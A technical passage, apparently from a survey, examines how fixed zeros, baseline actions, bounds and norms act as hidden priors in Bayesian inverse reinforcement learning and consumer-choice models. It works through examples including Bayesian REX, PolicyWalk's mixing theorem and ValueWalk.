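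The offset affects the demonstrator's choices only when those choices influence how long the task lasts. If every step ends the task with the same probability whatever the demonstrator does, the offset adds the same amount to the value of every action and cancels, so variation in the length of demonstrations is not enough to identify it. A recording that stops when the demonstrator reaches the goal can therefore mislead an analyst who treats the last frame as a zero-reward end state. The demonstrator may have stayed at the goal and kept receiving reward there, but the analyst has to infer negative rewards in the other states to explain the hurry to reach it.

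The implications of fixing a reward at zero also depend on the noise model. Suppose the only choice at each step is to continue or stop, and both actions have reward zero. Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator continues half the time. With γ = 0.9 and a noise level of 1, a soft-optimal demonstrator continues 84 percent of the time, because it receives a bonus for randomness only while it still has choices to make. If the observed demonstrator stops half the time, the inferred reward for continuing is 0 under the first model and −0.62 under the second.

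Kang makes a related point about the economists' version, in which random shocks to each action's reward replace the bonus. If the shocks continue forever, changing their mean shifts every value by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged. If they stop when the task ends, their mean acts as an offset, and the policy depends on it.

### The baseline action

When rewards depend on both state and action, setting a single reward to zero is not enough to identify the rest, because shaping can add a different potential in every state. Setting one action's reward to zero in every state gives one equation for each potential. Economists have long used this constraint for options such as "buy nothing". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) traces it to John Rust's 1987 model of engine replacement, and points out that any policy that gives every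 action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. The constraint selects one of the rewards that explain the policy equally well, so it never worsens the fit.

To find the representative, take a soft-optimal demonstrator with a noise level of 1. Its policy satisfies

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s),

where V is the soft value, which includes the bonus for randomness. Solving for the reward gives

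r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a].

For the baseline action a₀, the left side is zero, so

V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s).

This is a recursion for V alone. Because γ is below 1, it has exactly one bounded solution, in which V(s) is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a₀ | s) over the states the agent would visit by always taking the baseline action. The previous equation then gives the reward of every other action. Applying the constraint requires only the policy and the transition probabilities.

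The recursion has the same form for Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator, but V becomes the ordinary optimal value and −log π(a₀ | s) becomes (1/β) log[π(a* | s) / π(a₀ | s)], where a* is the demonstrator's most probable action in s.

In the ten-state example, "stay put" is a natural baseline. In an ordinary state the demonstrator stays 1 percent of the time, so −log π is 4.60, and the discounted sum from staying forever is ten times that, or 45.95. At the goal the demonstrator stays 91 percent of the time, and the sum is 0.95. The reward for entering the goal is then −0.10 + 45.95 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 45, or 9 after division by β = 5. Using "go to state 1" as the baseline instead gives very different rewards.

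| Representative | Entering the goal | Staying at the goal | Leaving the goal | Any other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline "stay put" | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Baseline "go to state 1" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-policy reward | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

Under the first baseline, the demonstrator receives a large positive reward for arriving, an equally large negative reward for leaving, and zero reward for being there. The ordinary states have higher values because an agent in one of them can still collect the reward for arriving. The log-policy reward is the member of the class for which the value function is zero in every state. The first baseline's reward differs from it by V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a], where V is the value function under the first baseline, and this difference is pure shaping.

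The recursion needs a baseline action that the demonstrator takes reasonably often. If an analyst estimated the 1 percent in the example as 0.5 percent, V would rise by 6.9 in ordinary states, or 1.4 units of reward after division by β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports that an older method based on a fixed baseline action performs worse when that action is rare or there are many actions. The paper's own method also works with a constraint on the average reward under a reference policy, which avoids relying on a single action.

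### Which predictions survive a wrong zero

If the baseline action's true reward is not zero, the inferred rewards are wrong, but any prediction that all members of the class share is still right. These predictions include differences in value between policies and the agent's response to losing some of its options. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that they also include the agent's behavior at a different noise level. Predictions of how the agent responds to a known addition to the reward are also right, because adding the same bonus to two members of a class leaves their difference a shaping term.

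These predictions are no longer safe once the transition probabilities change, as a small replacement problem shows. The owner of a machine keeps or replaces it at each step. A new machine that the owner keeps becomes worn, a worn one stays worn, and replacement always yields a new one. The owner replaces a worn machine half the time and a new one 10 percent of the time. With γ = 0.9 and a noise level of 1, three representatives of this behavior are:

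| Representative | Keep new | Keep worn | Replace new | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping has zero reward | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | 0.53 |
| Replacing has zero reward | 3.65 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-policy reward | −0.11 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −0.69 |

If a subsidy adds one unit to the reward for replacing a worn machine, all three representatives predict that the owner would replace it 67 percent of the time. If new machines instead stop wearing out, the predictions are 28, 85 and 50 percent.

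The second prediction, 85 percent, is what most people would expect, because a machine that lasts forever is worth more. Under the first convention, the reward comes from replacing a worn machine, not from owning a new one, so a machine that never wears out removes all future chances to earn it. The log-policy reward predicts no change, in line with the earlier result about planning with Lazzati and Metelli's centroid. The rewards behind these predictions all fit the behavior before the change equally well.

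Percentage changes can also mislead, even when transitions are fixed. The second convention sets the cost of replacement to zero, so raising it by 10 percent has no effect. The analyst has to specify the change as an amount in units of the reward.

Setting a reward to zero therefore matters most when someone plans to change the environment, and the choice then needs a justification from outside the record of behavior. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests domain knowledge, for example that an outside option reasonably has no immediate reward. Measurement is better where it is possible. In medicine, for instance, a researcher may know the average outcome under standard care. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the zero with such an average. In an experiment with 20 actions, it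 combines records of behavior with a separate sample of outcomes and recovers the rewards more accurately than baseline-action methods that use behavior alone. This is as expected, because the sample of outcomes contains the information that behavior lacks.

### The prior behind the zero

Setting a baseline reward to zero can impose an unintended prior on the demonstrator's choices, even when it loses no generality. Suppose the demonstrator chooses once among three actions, and the researcher sets the baseline action's reward to zero and gives the other two independent standard normal rewards. The baseline is the best action only if both draws are negative, which has probability 1/4. With six actions, all five draws must be negative, which has probability 1/32. Changing the standard deviation does not affect either probability. A prior that treated the actions alike would give 1/3 and 1/6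 instead.

The same mechanism made an ordinary state the best of ten with probability 1/512. The effect accumulates over states. In a task with ten states and three actions that all lead to the same next states, the baseline action is best in every state with probability (1/4)¹⁰ under this prior, about one eighteenth of the (1/3)¹⁰ it would have if the prior treated the three actions symmetrically.

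The baseline is equally unlikely to be the worst action under this prior, so the researcher has in effect assumed that doing nothing is a middling option. The number of actions better than the baseline follows a binomial distribution. With six actions, the baseline ranks third or fourth with probability 5/8, compared with 1/3 if every rank were equally likely.

Lowering the mean of the other rewards does not solve this. With six actions, a mean of −0.52 raises the baseline's probability of being best to 1/6, but it reduces its probability of being worst to 0.25 percent, when that should also be 1/6.

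The problem comes from treating the remaining rewards as independent. They are differences from the baseline's reward, so they are correlated through that shared term. If six actions have independent standard normal rewards, the five differences each have variance 2 and pairwise correlation 1/2, and each action is best with probability 1/6.

### Evidence from consumer choice

Statisticians have documented the effect of a baseline on real data in a closely related model, the multinomial probit. It describes a consumer who assigns a utility to each product, adds normally distributed noise, and buys the product with the highest total. This amounts to reward inference for a single choice, except that the noise may be correlated between products. As with rewards, adding a constant to all utilities or rescaling them does not change which product the consumer buys. Analysts usually choose one product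 as the "base category" and subtract its utility from the others.

Burgette, Puelz and Hahn (2020), in *A symmetric prior for multinomial probit models*, examined how much the choice of base category affects predictions. One data set records which of six margarines each of 507 households bought first. They fitted the standard Bayesian model six times, each with a different base category, and predicted the probability of buying the store's own brand at various prices. At $0.20, the highest and lowest predictions differed by 19 percent. The fits disagreed over nearly the whole range of prices in the data, and simulation error was far too small to explain the disagreement.

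With 2,657 purchases of six laundry detergents, five of the six fits gave nearly the same predictions. The exception used a brand called All as the base category. Consumers rarely bought All despite its low price, and this fit predicted noticeably higher sales than the others did if the price fell further. The difference was meaningful only outside the range of observed prices. More data thus removed most of the base category's influence, except where the analyst had to extrapolate.

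These results confirm that a baseline can affect predictions, but they do not measure the 1/4 and 1/32 effect. Burgette and colleagues attribute the sensitivity mainly to the prior on the noise covariance. They fix the average utilities of three products, draw covariance matrices from a standard prior, and compute the probability that a consumer chooses a given product. The mean of this probability hardly depends on whether the product is the base category, but the probability varies over a narrower range when it is. The detergent result is also in the opposite direction from the simple calculation, which makes the baseline less likely to be best, because All had higher predicted sales when it was the base category.

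Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses independent noise of a fixed form, so it has no covariance prior, the main source of the margarine discrepancy. It still has a prior on the rewards themselves, but nobody seems to have measured that prior's practical effect.

In place of a base category, Burgette and colleagues propose a symmetric prior:

1. Require the utilities of the p products to sum to zero, and do the same for the coefficients that differ between products.
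2. Pick one product at random, each with probability 1/p, and leave it out.
3. Draw the coefficients and the noise covariance of the other products from standard priors.
4. Fill in the values for the omitted product so that the sums are zero.

The prior is still asymmetric for any one choice of omitted product, but averaging over all p choices treats the products alike. The sampler also updates which product is omitted, so the posterior is an average of p models weighted by how well they explain the data. In both data sets, the predictions fell between those of the fits with different base categories.

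They also simulated 50 data sets with 750 consumers and six products, and compared predicted with true purchase probabilities. The symmetric prior was more accurate than the median base category in 41 data sets and more accurate than all six in 18. If all seven methods were equally good, each would be expected to be the most accurate in about 7 of the 50. According to the text, the symmetric prior was never the worst, but according to a figure caption, it was the worst in one data set.

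The simulation favors the symmetric prior because its noise covariances came from a distribution that treats all products alike. An asymmetric prior might do better if an analyst knows that one option is special, perhaps because it means buying nothing. Burgette and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with subtracting a base category, as long as the prior compensates for the asymmetry. They think compensating is quite difficult for the covariance, but it is easy for rewards with independent noise, as the projection above shows.

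*Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model* (Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering, 2021) extends the method to 50 products. It avoids singling out one product when fixing the scale of the utilities, but it still fixes their location by subtracting the utility of a base category, and it puts a zero-mean normal prior on the coefficients. If the 49 remaining intercepts were independent and nothing else distinguished the products, the base category would have the highest average utility with probability 1/2⁴⁹, or about 1 in 560 trillion.

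### A non-negative return for the worst demonstration

The sampler for Bayesian REX uses a similar but looser constraint. Brown and colleagues give zero prior probability to any weight vector that gives the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return. (Their printed formula tests whether an exponential is below zero, which never happens, but the accompanying text is clear.) They introduce the constraint to make the learned rewards work well for training an agent. This makes sense in a game that the agent can lose, because an agent with negative rewards at every step would try to lose quickly.

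Brown and colleagues' claim that the constraint "simply shifts the range of learned returns" does not hold for their model. They argue that rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them leaves the likelihood of the rankings unchanged, but their reward w · φ(s) can shift by a constant only if some combination of the 64 learned features has the same value in every state. Even then, the shift would change the likelihood of rankings between games of different lengths, and the unit norm would shrink the other differences in reward.

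The constraint discards weight vectors rather than shifting the rewards. It removes the half of the sphere where w · Φ₁ < 0, where Φ₁ holds the feature totals of the worst demonstration. Brown and colleagues are right that this does not change the likelihood ratio of any two remaining vectors, but the posterior also depends on which vectors remain.

Suppose there are two features, and the worst demonstration has feature totals (2, 0) while a better one has (3, 1). Under a uniform prior on the circle, the better demonstration has the higher return with probability 50 percent. The constraint removes every vector with a negative first weight, which raises the probability to 75 percent before anyone has supplied a ranking. If the better demonstration had totals (1, 1) instead, the probability would fall to 25 percent. In any number of dimensions, the probability is 1 − α/180°, where α is the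 angle between Φ₁ and the difference in feature totals. The constraint leaves the prior distribution of the return differences unchanged only when Φ₁ is at right angles to all the differences in feature totals.

The constraint also affects conclusions that the rankings leave open. In the first version of the example, if the demonstrator is certain to prefer the better demonstration, the first weight is positive with probability 75 percent without the constraint and 100 percent with it.

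Because an empty trajectory has a return of zero, this prior can be read as adding one more noise-free preference comparison, in which the worst demonstration is at least as good as not playing. That belief about the demonstrator's values may well be reasonable for a game, but it is not a normalization.

### The policy that does nothing

A reward that favors survival can lead an agent to survive without playing. Brown and colleagues tested for this with a policy that never acts. In the shooting game Beam Rider, this policy scores nothing but lasts 99,994 steps, until the emulator times out. The table compares it with the best of four policies that the researchers had partly trained on the true score.

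| Game | Policy | Mean return under the posterior | 5 percent quantile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider | Never acts | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 | 1,021 |
| Breakout | Never acts | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Seaquest | Best partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 | 2,265 |
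| Seaquest | Never acts | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

In all three games, doing nothing has a higher posterior mean than playing. Brown and colleagues emphasize the low quantile in Beam Rider, which a cautious user would take as a warning. The user would get no such warning in Seaquest, where even the 5 percent quantile for doing nothing is far above that for playing.

The comparison in Beam Rider depends on a tiny reward per step. The idle policy averages 0.001 per step and the playing policy 0.019, but the idle policy collects reward for 34 times as long. Subtracting 0.0005 from every step's reward would reverse their ranking.

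Brown and colleagues report no comparison with and without the non-negative return prior, so it is unclear whether the prior explains the idle policy's return. The prior could contribute because it favors weight vectors that reward the kind of states in the worst demonstration. But the idle policy visits states unlike those in the demonstrations, so its return may be high or low for other reasons. The large negative quantile shows that the prior does not force the idle policy's return to be positive.

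It is unclear whether these evaluations used the prior. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one game by the idle policy to the demonstrations, ranked it below all the original ones, and ran the sampler again. The idle policy's mean return fell to −5.0. If the constraint had applied to the new worst demonstration, that game's return could not have been negative in any sample. Idle games of Breakout should all look much the same, so the policy's mean return should not have been so negative either. The constraint may have stayed on the old worst demonstration, or the evaluations may not have used it.

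Brown and colleagues' Space Invaders games provide better evidence that length itself distorts the returns. One of the authors played in several styles. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored 0 points but lasted 938 steps, and its mean return under the posterior was 83.0. Shooting only every other column of aliens scored 315 points in 728 steps, with a mean return of 56.2. When they compared only the first 600 steps of each game, so that any constant per-step offset in the reward cancelled, shooting had the higher mean return, at 34.6 compared with 32.4 for hiding.

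## Reward scale, assumed rationality and the speed of samplers

A fixed zero mostly concerns a reward's offset. Bounds and norms also restrict its scale, and for a noisy demonstrator the data cannot separate that scale from the rationality parameter β. If every reward doubles, every optimal Q-value doubles too. The softmax likelihood contains these values only as βQ∗, so for any c > 0

L(D | R, β) = L(D | cR, β/c).

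The data constrain the product of the rationality parameter β and the reward R, but not β and R separately. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, given β, the policy determines how much worse each action is than the best one. Halving the assumed β doubles all of these inferred differences.

The usual remedy is to fix one factor. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that multiplying the coefficient α and a vector of other coefficients by the same number multiplies the value function by that number. It then sets α to 1, including in its Bayesian version, and estimates only the other coefficients, so any prior on them is a prior on their ratios to α. Similarly, once β is fixed, a prior on the reward is a prior on βR, and a bound on the reward is an assumption about how reliably the demonstrator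 picks good actions.

For rewards between −Rmax and Rmax that depend on the state alone, this claim is easy to calculate. The value of a next state lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so two actions in the same state have Q-values that differ by at most

Δ = 2γRmax/(1 − γ).

If there are only two actions, the demonstrator takes the better one with probability at most 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

### The rapid-mixing theorem

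Ramachandran and Amir had a computational reason to prefer small rewards. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors. At each step it proposes a neighboring grid point, updates the optimal policy if necessary, and accepts or rejects the proposal according to the ratio of posterior densities. They prove that the sampler converges quickly under a uniform prior on a box, provided that Rmax = O(1/N) for N states.

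The proof relies on a lemma by Applegate and Kannan. Let f be the logarithm of the density on a cube with n dimensions and half-width d. The lemma has two conditions:

- f changes by at most L‖x − y‖ between any two points, where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry;
- f is nearly concave: f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y) − κ for every λ between 0 and 1.

The chain then comes within ε of its target in O(n²d²L²e^(2κ) log(1/ε)) steps. (Ramachandran and Amir write α and β for L and κ, but their β is not the rationality parameter.) A concave f has no separate peaks. A larger κ allows deeper valleys between peaks, and a chain can get stuck on one side of a valley. The bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with κ.

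Ramachandran and Amir take f(R) = β Σ Q∗(sᵢ, aᵢ). For any fixed policy, the corresponding sum of Q-values is linear in R and never exceeds f. Both sums lie between −βNRmax/(1 − γ) and βNRmax/(1 − γ), so f exceeds a linear function by at most

κ = 2βNRmax/(1 − γ),

and the second condition follows. With Rmax = O(1/N), κ stays bounded as N grows, and the number of steps is O(N² log(1/ε)).

Several details of the proof need repair. The sum runs over recorded actions, but the bound multiplies by the number of states, N, which works only if the record contains at most N actions. For a record of m actions, Rmax has to shrink like 1/m, so more data requires a smaller box. Ramachandran and Amir also obtain L by dividing the largest change in f by the width of the box, which does not limit the slope between nearby points. This error is harmless because the slope is at most βm/(1 − γ) anyway.

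The proof also leaves out the softmax denominator, as their posterior does. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) calls this form of the posterior an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach, but the omission matters little for the theorem. With the denominator restored, the log probability of each recorded action lies within βΔ of its value for a random choice, so the log-likelihood of m actions varies by at most 2mβΔ over the whole box. It is therefore within 2mβΔ of a constant function, which is concave, and the second condition holds with κ = 2mβΔ. This κ is again bounded if Rmax = O(1/m). Restoring the denominator also at most doubles the slope.

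This version of the argument also explains why the sampler is fast. If the log-likelihood varies by at most κ over the box, no reward function in the box can be more than e^κ times as probable as another, whatever the demonstrator did. The same bound holds for the original formula, with its own κ. The theorem's guarantee of quick convergence therefore relies on the posterior being close to the uniform prior.

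### One hundred states

With N = 100, one recorded action per state, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the natural reading of the condition gives Rmax = 0.01. Then Δ = 0.18, and the demonstrator takes the better of two actions with probability at most 0.545. Reaching that maximum requires an irrevocable choice between the best possible future and the worst. If the demonstrator can move from any state to any other, as in the ten-state task, the best of the 100 moves has probability at most 1.02 percent, compared with 1 percent for a random choice. The model therefore treats the demonstrator as nearly indifferent to outcomes, whatever the data. Even after a thousand correct choices in a row between two actions, it gives the next correct choice a probability of at most 0.545.

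The table gives the calculation for other bounds, using the κ of the original proof.

| βRmax | Highest probability of the better of two actions | κ | The factor e^(2κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.502 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.545 | 20 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.1 | 0.858 | 200 | 5 × 10¹⁷³ |
| 1 | Above 0.9999999 | 2,000 | More than 10¹⁷³⁷ |

Any single problem satisfies "Rmax = O(1/N)" for some constant, so whether the guarantee is useful depends on the constant. Even the box with Rmax = 0.01 has a factor of 2 × 10¹⁷, and a factor small enough to make the guarantee useful requires a demonstrator who is right only 50.2 percent of the time.

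These are upper limits, and a real chain may converge much faster. However, practical runs seem not to have met the theorem's conditions. Ramachandran and Amir plot posterior samples for a 16-state problem that spread between −1 and 1, so they either used a larger box than 1/16 or rescaled the samples. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* reports that the chain's starting point mattered most for the 2007 method, which suggests slow mixing, because the starting point soon stops affecting a chain that mixes rapidly.

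### Rescaling afterwards

Restricting rewards to a small box affects the posterior, because the likelihood depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying the samples by 100 gives exactly the posterior for rewards up to 1 and β = 0.01. Ramachandran and Amir consider the box "not really a restriction", since one can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing its optimal policy. This holds for any given reward function, but the rescaling doesn't undo the box's effect on the mean.

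Such an assumption can reverse a decision. Suppose a host offers a guest coffee 100 times, and the guest accepts 60 times. The host also offers cake ten times, and the guest accepts once. Declining has reward zero, the rewards of coffee and cake have independent uniform priors between −Rmax and Rmax, and β = 1. The posterior means are:

| Bound | Coffee | Cake | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rmax = 0.01, means multiplied by 100 | 0.033 | −0.013 | 0.020 |
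| Rmax = 1 | 0.41 | −0.67 | −0.26 |

A host who has to serve both or neither would serve both based on the first row and neither based on the second. With tiny rewards the log-likelihood is almost a straight line, so each mean depends only on acceptances minus refusals, which is +20 for coffee and −8 for cake. With the wider bound, the means also depend on the rates. Nine refusals out of ten indicate a strong dislike, whereas 60 acceptances out of 100 indicate a mild preference. The two rows therefore differ by more than a constant factor.

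Raising β to 100 while keeping Rmax at 0.01 gives the right posterior, up to the units of reward. It also raises κ from 20 to 2,000, the same value as for β = 1 and Rmax = 1, because κ depends only on the product βRmax. A small Rmax therefore makes sampling easier only to the extent that it makes the assumed demonstrator less rational.

### Balls and spheres

A unit norm fixes the scale of a weight vector, and a uniform prior on the unit ball comes close to doing so when there are many features. The fraction of a d-dimensional unit ball's volume within radius r is rᵈ, so with ten features half of the volume lies beyond radius 0.93, and only 1 part in 1,024 lies within radius 0.5. With 64 features, the median radius is 0.99.

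With a known β, this amounts to expecting people to be about as consistent as the model allows. Suppose the direction of the ten-weight vector is known, and the log odds that a person chooses the higher-valued answer in each comparison equal the vector's length r. The person chooses that answer 73 percent of the time at r = 1 and 57 percent of the time at r = 0.3. The ball's prior density for the length is proportional to r⁹, so it favors r = 1 over r = 0.3 by a factor of about 51,000. If the true length is 0.3, it takes about 190 answers on average to cancel this factor. On the sphere, no number of answers can shift the estimate to 0.3, because every vector has length 1.

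### What a value of beta means

Brown and colleagues use β = 1 for Atari and β = 50 for small gridworlds. These values are not comparable because the effect of β depends on the size of the quantities it multiplies, which in Atari are returns summed over long trajectories.

In Brown and colleagues' evaluations, a person played one 1,000-step game of Beam Rider well and another badly, and the mean posterior returns were 12.4 and 10.7. With β = 1, this difference of 1.7 means that a judge would rank the two games correctly with probability 85 percent. In the racing game Enduro, one 3,325-step game of good driving had a mean return of 246.7, and one in which the player alternated between passing cars and falling back had 230.0. This difference of 16.7 implies about one wrong ranking in 18 million. The model therefore assumes a far more reliable judge in Enduro than in Beam Rider, although the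 norm of the weights and the value of β are the same in both games.

The length of the games matters for the same reason. Another Beam Rider player avoided shooting enemies and steered into their bullets, and got a mean return of 6.6, 5.8 below the good game. The assumed judge would rank this pair correctly with 99.7 percent probability. If the difference accumulates evenly, clips of 100 steps differ by 0.58, and the probability of a correct ranking falls to 64 percent.

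In the gridworlds, rewards combine four binary features with weights from the L1 ball, so the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1. With β = 50, the better of two actions is chosen with probability 99.3 percent if its Q-value is 0.1 higher. The probability of choosing an action over its only alternative rises from 10 to 90 percent as the difference between their Q-values increases by 4.4/β, or 0.09 for β = 50. Each demonstrated choice therefore nearly rules out all reward functions on one side of a boundary, and the posterior's width depends mainly on how many different choices there are. With β = 1, the same rise in probability would require an increase of 4.4, which is more than the largest reward difference between two cells, and the same demonstrations would give a much more diffuse posterior.

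Brown and colleagues also remove duplicates from the gridworld demonstrations. This is reasonable for optimal demonstrators, because their repeated choices add little information. But the frequency of each choice is the evidence about βR, so once the duplicates are gone, β = 50 and the prior mostly determine the reward scale.

### Sampling without a constraint

Researchers often constrain rewards because an unconstrained sampler would drift. In the ten-state task with a flat prior, a grid walk with steps of 0.1 changes one reward at a time, which moves the average reward by 0.01. Nothing pulls the average back, so it has typically moved by about 10 after a million accepted steps and by about 100 after 100 million. Any estimate of a single state's reward therefore depends on how long the chain has run.

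The differences between rewards can still converge. The offset affects neither the acceptance probability nor the proposed change in these differences, so the differences themselves form a Markov chain, which targets the right distribution if their posterior is proper. Subtracting each recorded draw's average reward from its rewards then gives valid samples. Convergence should be checked on these normalized draws, since the raw rewards never converge.

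Sampling is harder when nothing constrains the reward scale. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. Suppose also that the vector has ten dimensions and each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every weight. Without data, the vector's length after a million steps is about 316, and a typical step then turns it by only 0.001 radians. The chain therefore explores directions more and more slowly as it drifts outward. Rescaling the draws to unit length doesn't help, because consecutive draws still point in almost the same direction.

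A proper prior on the full space prevents both kinds of drift. The researcher can give the weights a wide Gaussian prior, sample without constraints, and normalize the draws afterwards. If the likelihood depends only on the equivalence class, the normalized draws follow the posterior under the projected prior, as shown earlier. For an optimal demonstrator, the width of the Gaussian has no effect on the distribution of directions. For a noisy demonstrator with known β, the width is a substantive assumption, and normalizing the draws discards the data's information about the scale.

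Statisticians who fit the multinomial probit, the consumer-choice model of the previous section, often add a working parameter, which the data cannot inform, to make their samplers move more freely. For rewards this could work as follows:

1. State a prior p(u) on the unit-length weight vectors u.
2. Give a length r its own proper prior, independent of u.
3. Run the sampler on w = ru, with a likelihood that uses only w/‖w‖.
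4. Record w/‖w‖ and discard the length.

Averaging over r gives back p(u), so the prior on r affects the sampler's speed but not the result. If p(u) is uniform on the L2 sphere and r² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, w has a standard Gaussian prior, which any general-purpose sampler can handle. This approach is useful in practice because the researcher has to specify p(u) first, instead of inheriting it from the sampler's geometry.

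### Treating beta as unknown

When the demonstrator's reliability is unknown, the model can include a prior on β. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* uses a gamma prior. Its basic sampler draws a reward function and a β from their priors, computes the softmax policy, and accepts the pair according to how probable the demonstrations are under that policy. In experiments with simulated softmax demonstrators, policies based on the inferred preferences achieved the demonstrator's aims better than the demonstrator did. The experiments do not isolate the effect of treating β as unknown.

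A prior on β removes the hard limit on reliability. With Rmax = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a demonstrator who takes the better of two actions 90 percent of the time needs a β of at least 12.2. A gamma prior allows such values but can make them very unlikely. Under an exponential prior with mean 1, which is a gamma distribution, the probability that β exceeds 12.2 is about 1 in 200,000, so the prior on β has to suit the units of the reward.

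Joint inference cannot separate β from R either. Among pairs with the same product βR, the posterior keeps the relative probabilities set by the prior. Such pairs can be distinguished only with outside information, such as the demonstrator's choices in another task with known rewards. Those choices help only if the noise has the same source in both tasks. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, the noise may represent unobserved influences on utility, limited precision or a deliberate regularizer, and each interpretation implies different predictions when circumstances change.

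Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate the reward function from β through the prior. They give the rewards a Dirichlet prior, which forces them to be non-negative and sum to 1 over the states. They say that this constraint clearly separates the two, and they compare it to a bound on the reward's norm.

The comparison to a bound is apt, but the constraint only partly separates reward scale from β. A fixed sum determines the average reward, and therefore the offset, but not the size of the differences between rewards. Non-negativity only limits how large those differences can be. In the ten-state task, a reward of 0.55 at the goal and 0.05 elsewhere sums to 1, as does a reward of 0.325 at the goal and 0.075 elsewhere, although the second gap is half as large. With β = 10 for the first reward and β = 20 for the second, the demonstrator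 moves to the goal 91 percent of the time in both cases.

### A prior on optimality

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also offer an alternative to the softmax, which they call "rather awkward and hard to justify". They find it more natural to say how much value the demonstrator may be losing. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward function if it loses at most ε compared with the best policy, and they put a prior on ε. The inference has four steps:

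1. Combine a prior over policies with the record to get a posterior over the demonstrator's policy, and sample policies from it.
2. Choose or sample a set of candidate reward functions.
3. Compute the loss of every sampled policy under every candidate.
4. For each policy and each ε, keep the candidates for which the policy is ε-optimal, and average over ε according to its prior.

For a finite set of candidates, they prove a bound on the number of policy samples needed to estimate values accurately. In their experiments, this approach was much more efficient for long demonstrations than sampling rewards and β from the prior, although each run took longer by a constant factor.

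The scale problem remains because ε has the same units as the value function. With Rmax = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, no policy's value can be more than 0.18 below the optimum. If ε has an exponential prior with mean 1, it exceeds 0.18 with probability 84 percent. When it does, every policy is ε-optimal for every reward function in the box, and the demonstrations carry no information about the reward. Doubling all rewards leaves the inferred reward shape unchanged only if the prior mean of ε also doubles. Reward functions whose values differ only slightly also make almost any policy ε-optimal, so the method relies on the measure over candidates to keep these functions from dominating.

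Still, ε may be easier to think about than β. Few people have a sense of what value β should take, but a researcher can ask how many minutes a commuter might waste on a bad route.

### ValueWalk and variational methods

Bajgar and colleagues set the reward scale with a fixed β and a proper prior, without a box or norm constraint. In their gridworld experiment, each reward has an independent normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10, and β is 3 unless they state otherwise. The actual rewards include 10 for the goal and −30 for an unsafe cell, so that standard deviation is sensible.

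This wide prior on the reward would not be neutral in general, because it implies confidence that the demonstrator is reliable, the opposite of what the small box implies. In a single choice between two actions with independent rewards, it gives 96 percent probability to demonstrators who take the better action more than 90 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 and the same β, the figure is 60 percent. For their control tasks, Bajgar and colleagues use a Gaussian process with a fixed scale of 1, so they expect weaker preferences per step there.

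The ValueWalk sampler is fast because it moves through Q-values and computes the reward from them, not because rewards are small. It computes the reward as R = (I − γP)Q, where P contains the transition probabilities between state–action pairs under the policy that Q implies. This avoids solving a planning problem at each step. It also makes gradients quick to compute, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can propose distant points that are still likely to be accepted. The table gives the computing time per effective sample, which is the time needed to gain as much information as one independent sample would provide.

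| Number of states | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 seconds | 0.80 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| 36 | 9.00 seconds | 4.18 seconds | 0.71 seconds |
| 144 | 246.43 seconds | 18.44 seconds | 0.77 seconds |

On the nine-state grid, statistical tests could not distinguish PolicyWalk's reward samples from ValueWalk's. Better proposals therefore provided the speed that the 2007 theorem sought by restricting rewards to a small box, and they did so without changing the assumed rationality.

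Sampling Q-values instead of rewards can also introduce a hidden prior. Converting a prior density on rewards into one on Q-values requires multiplying it by det(I − γP). Bajgar and colleagues include this factor in their algorithm but report that omitting it made no significant difference in practice. It could matter when the data are weak. In the earlier two-state example with γ = 0.9, omitting the factor would increase the weight of policies that stay in state 1 tenfold relative to those that leave, because their determinant is a tenth as large. The version of the algorithm for continuous states has no such factor and samples the parameters of a function that approximates Q, so the effective prior on rewards also depends on how the researcher parameterizes that function.

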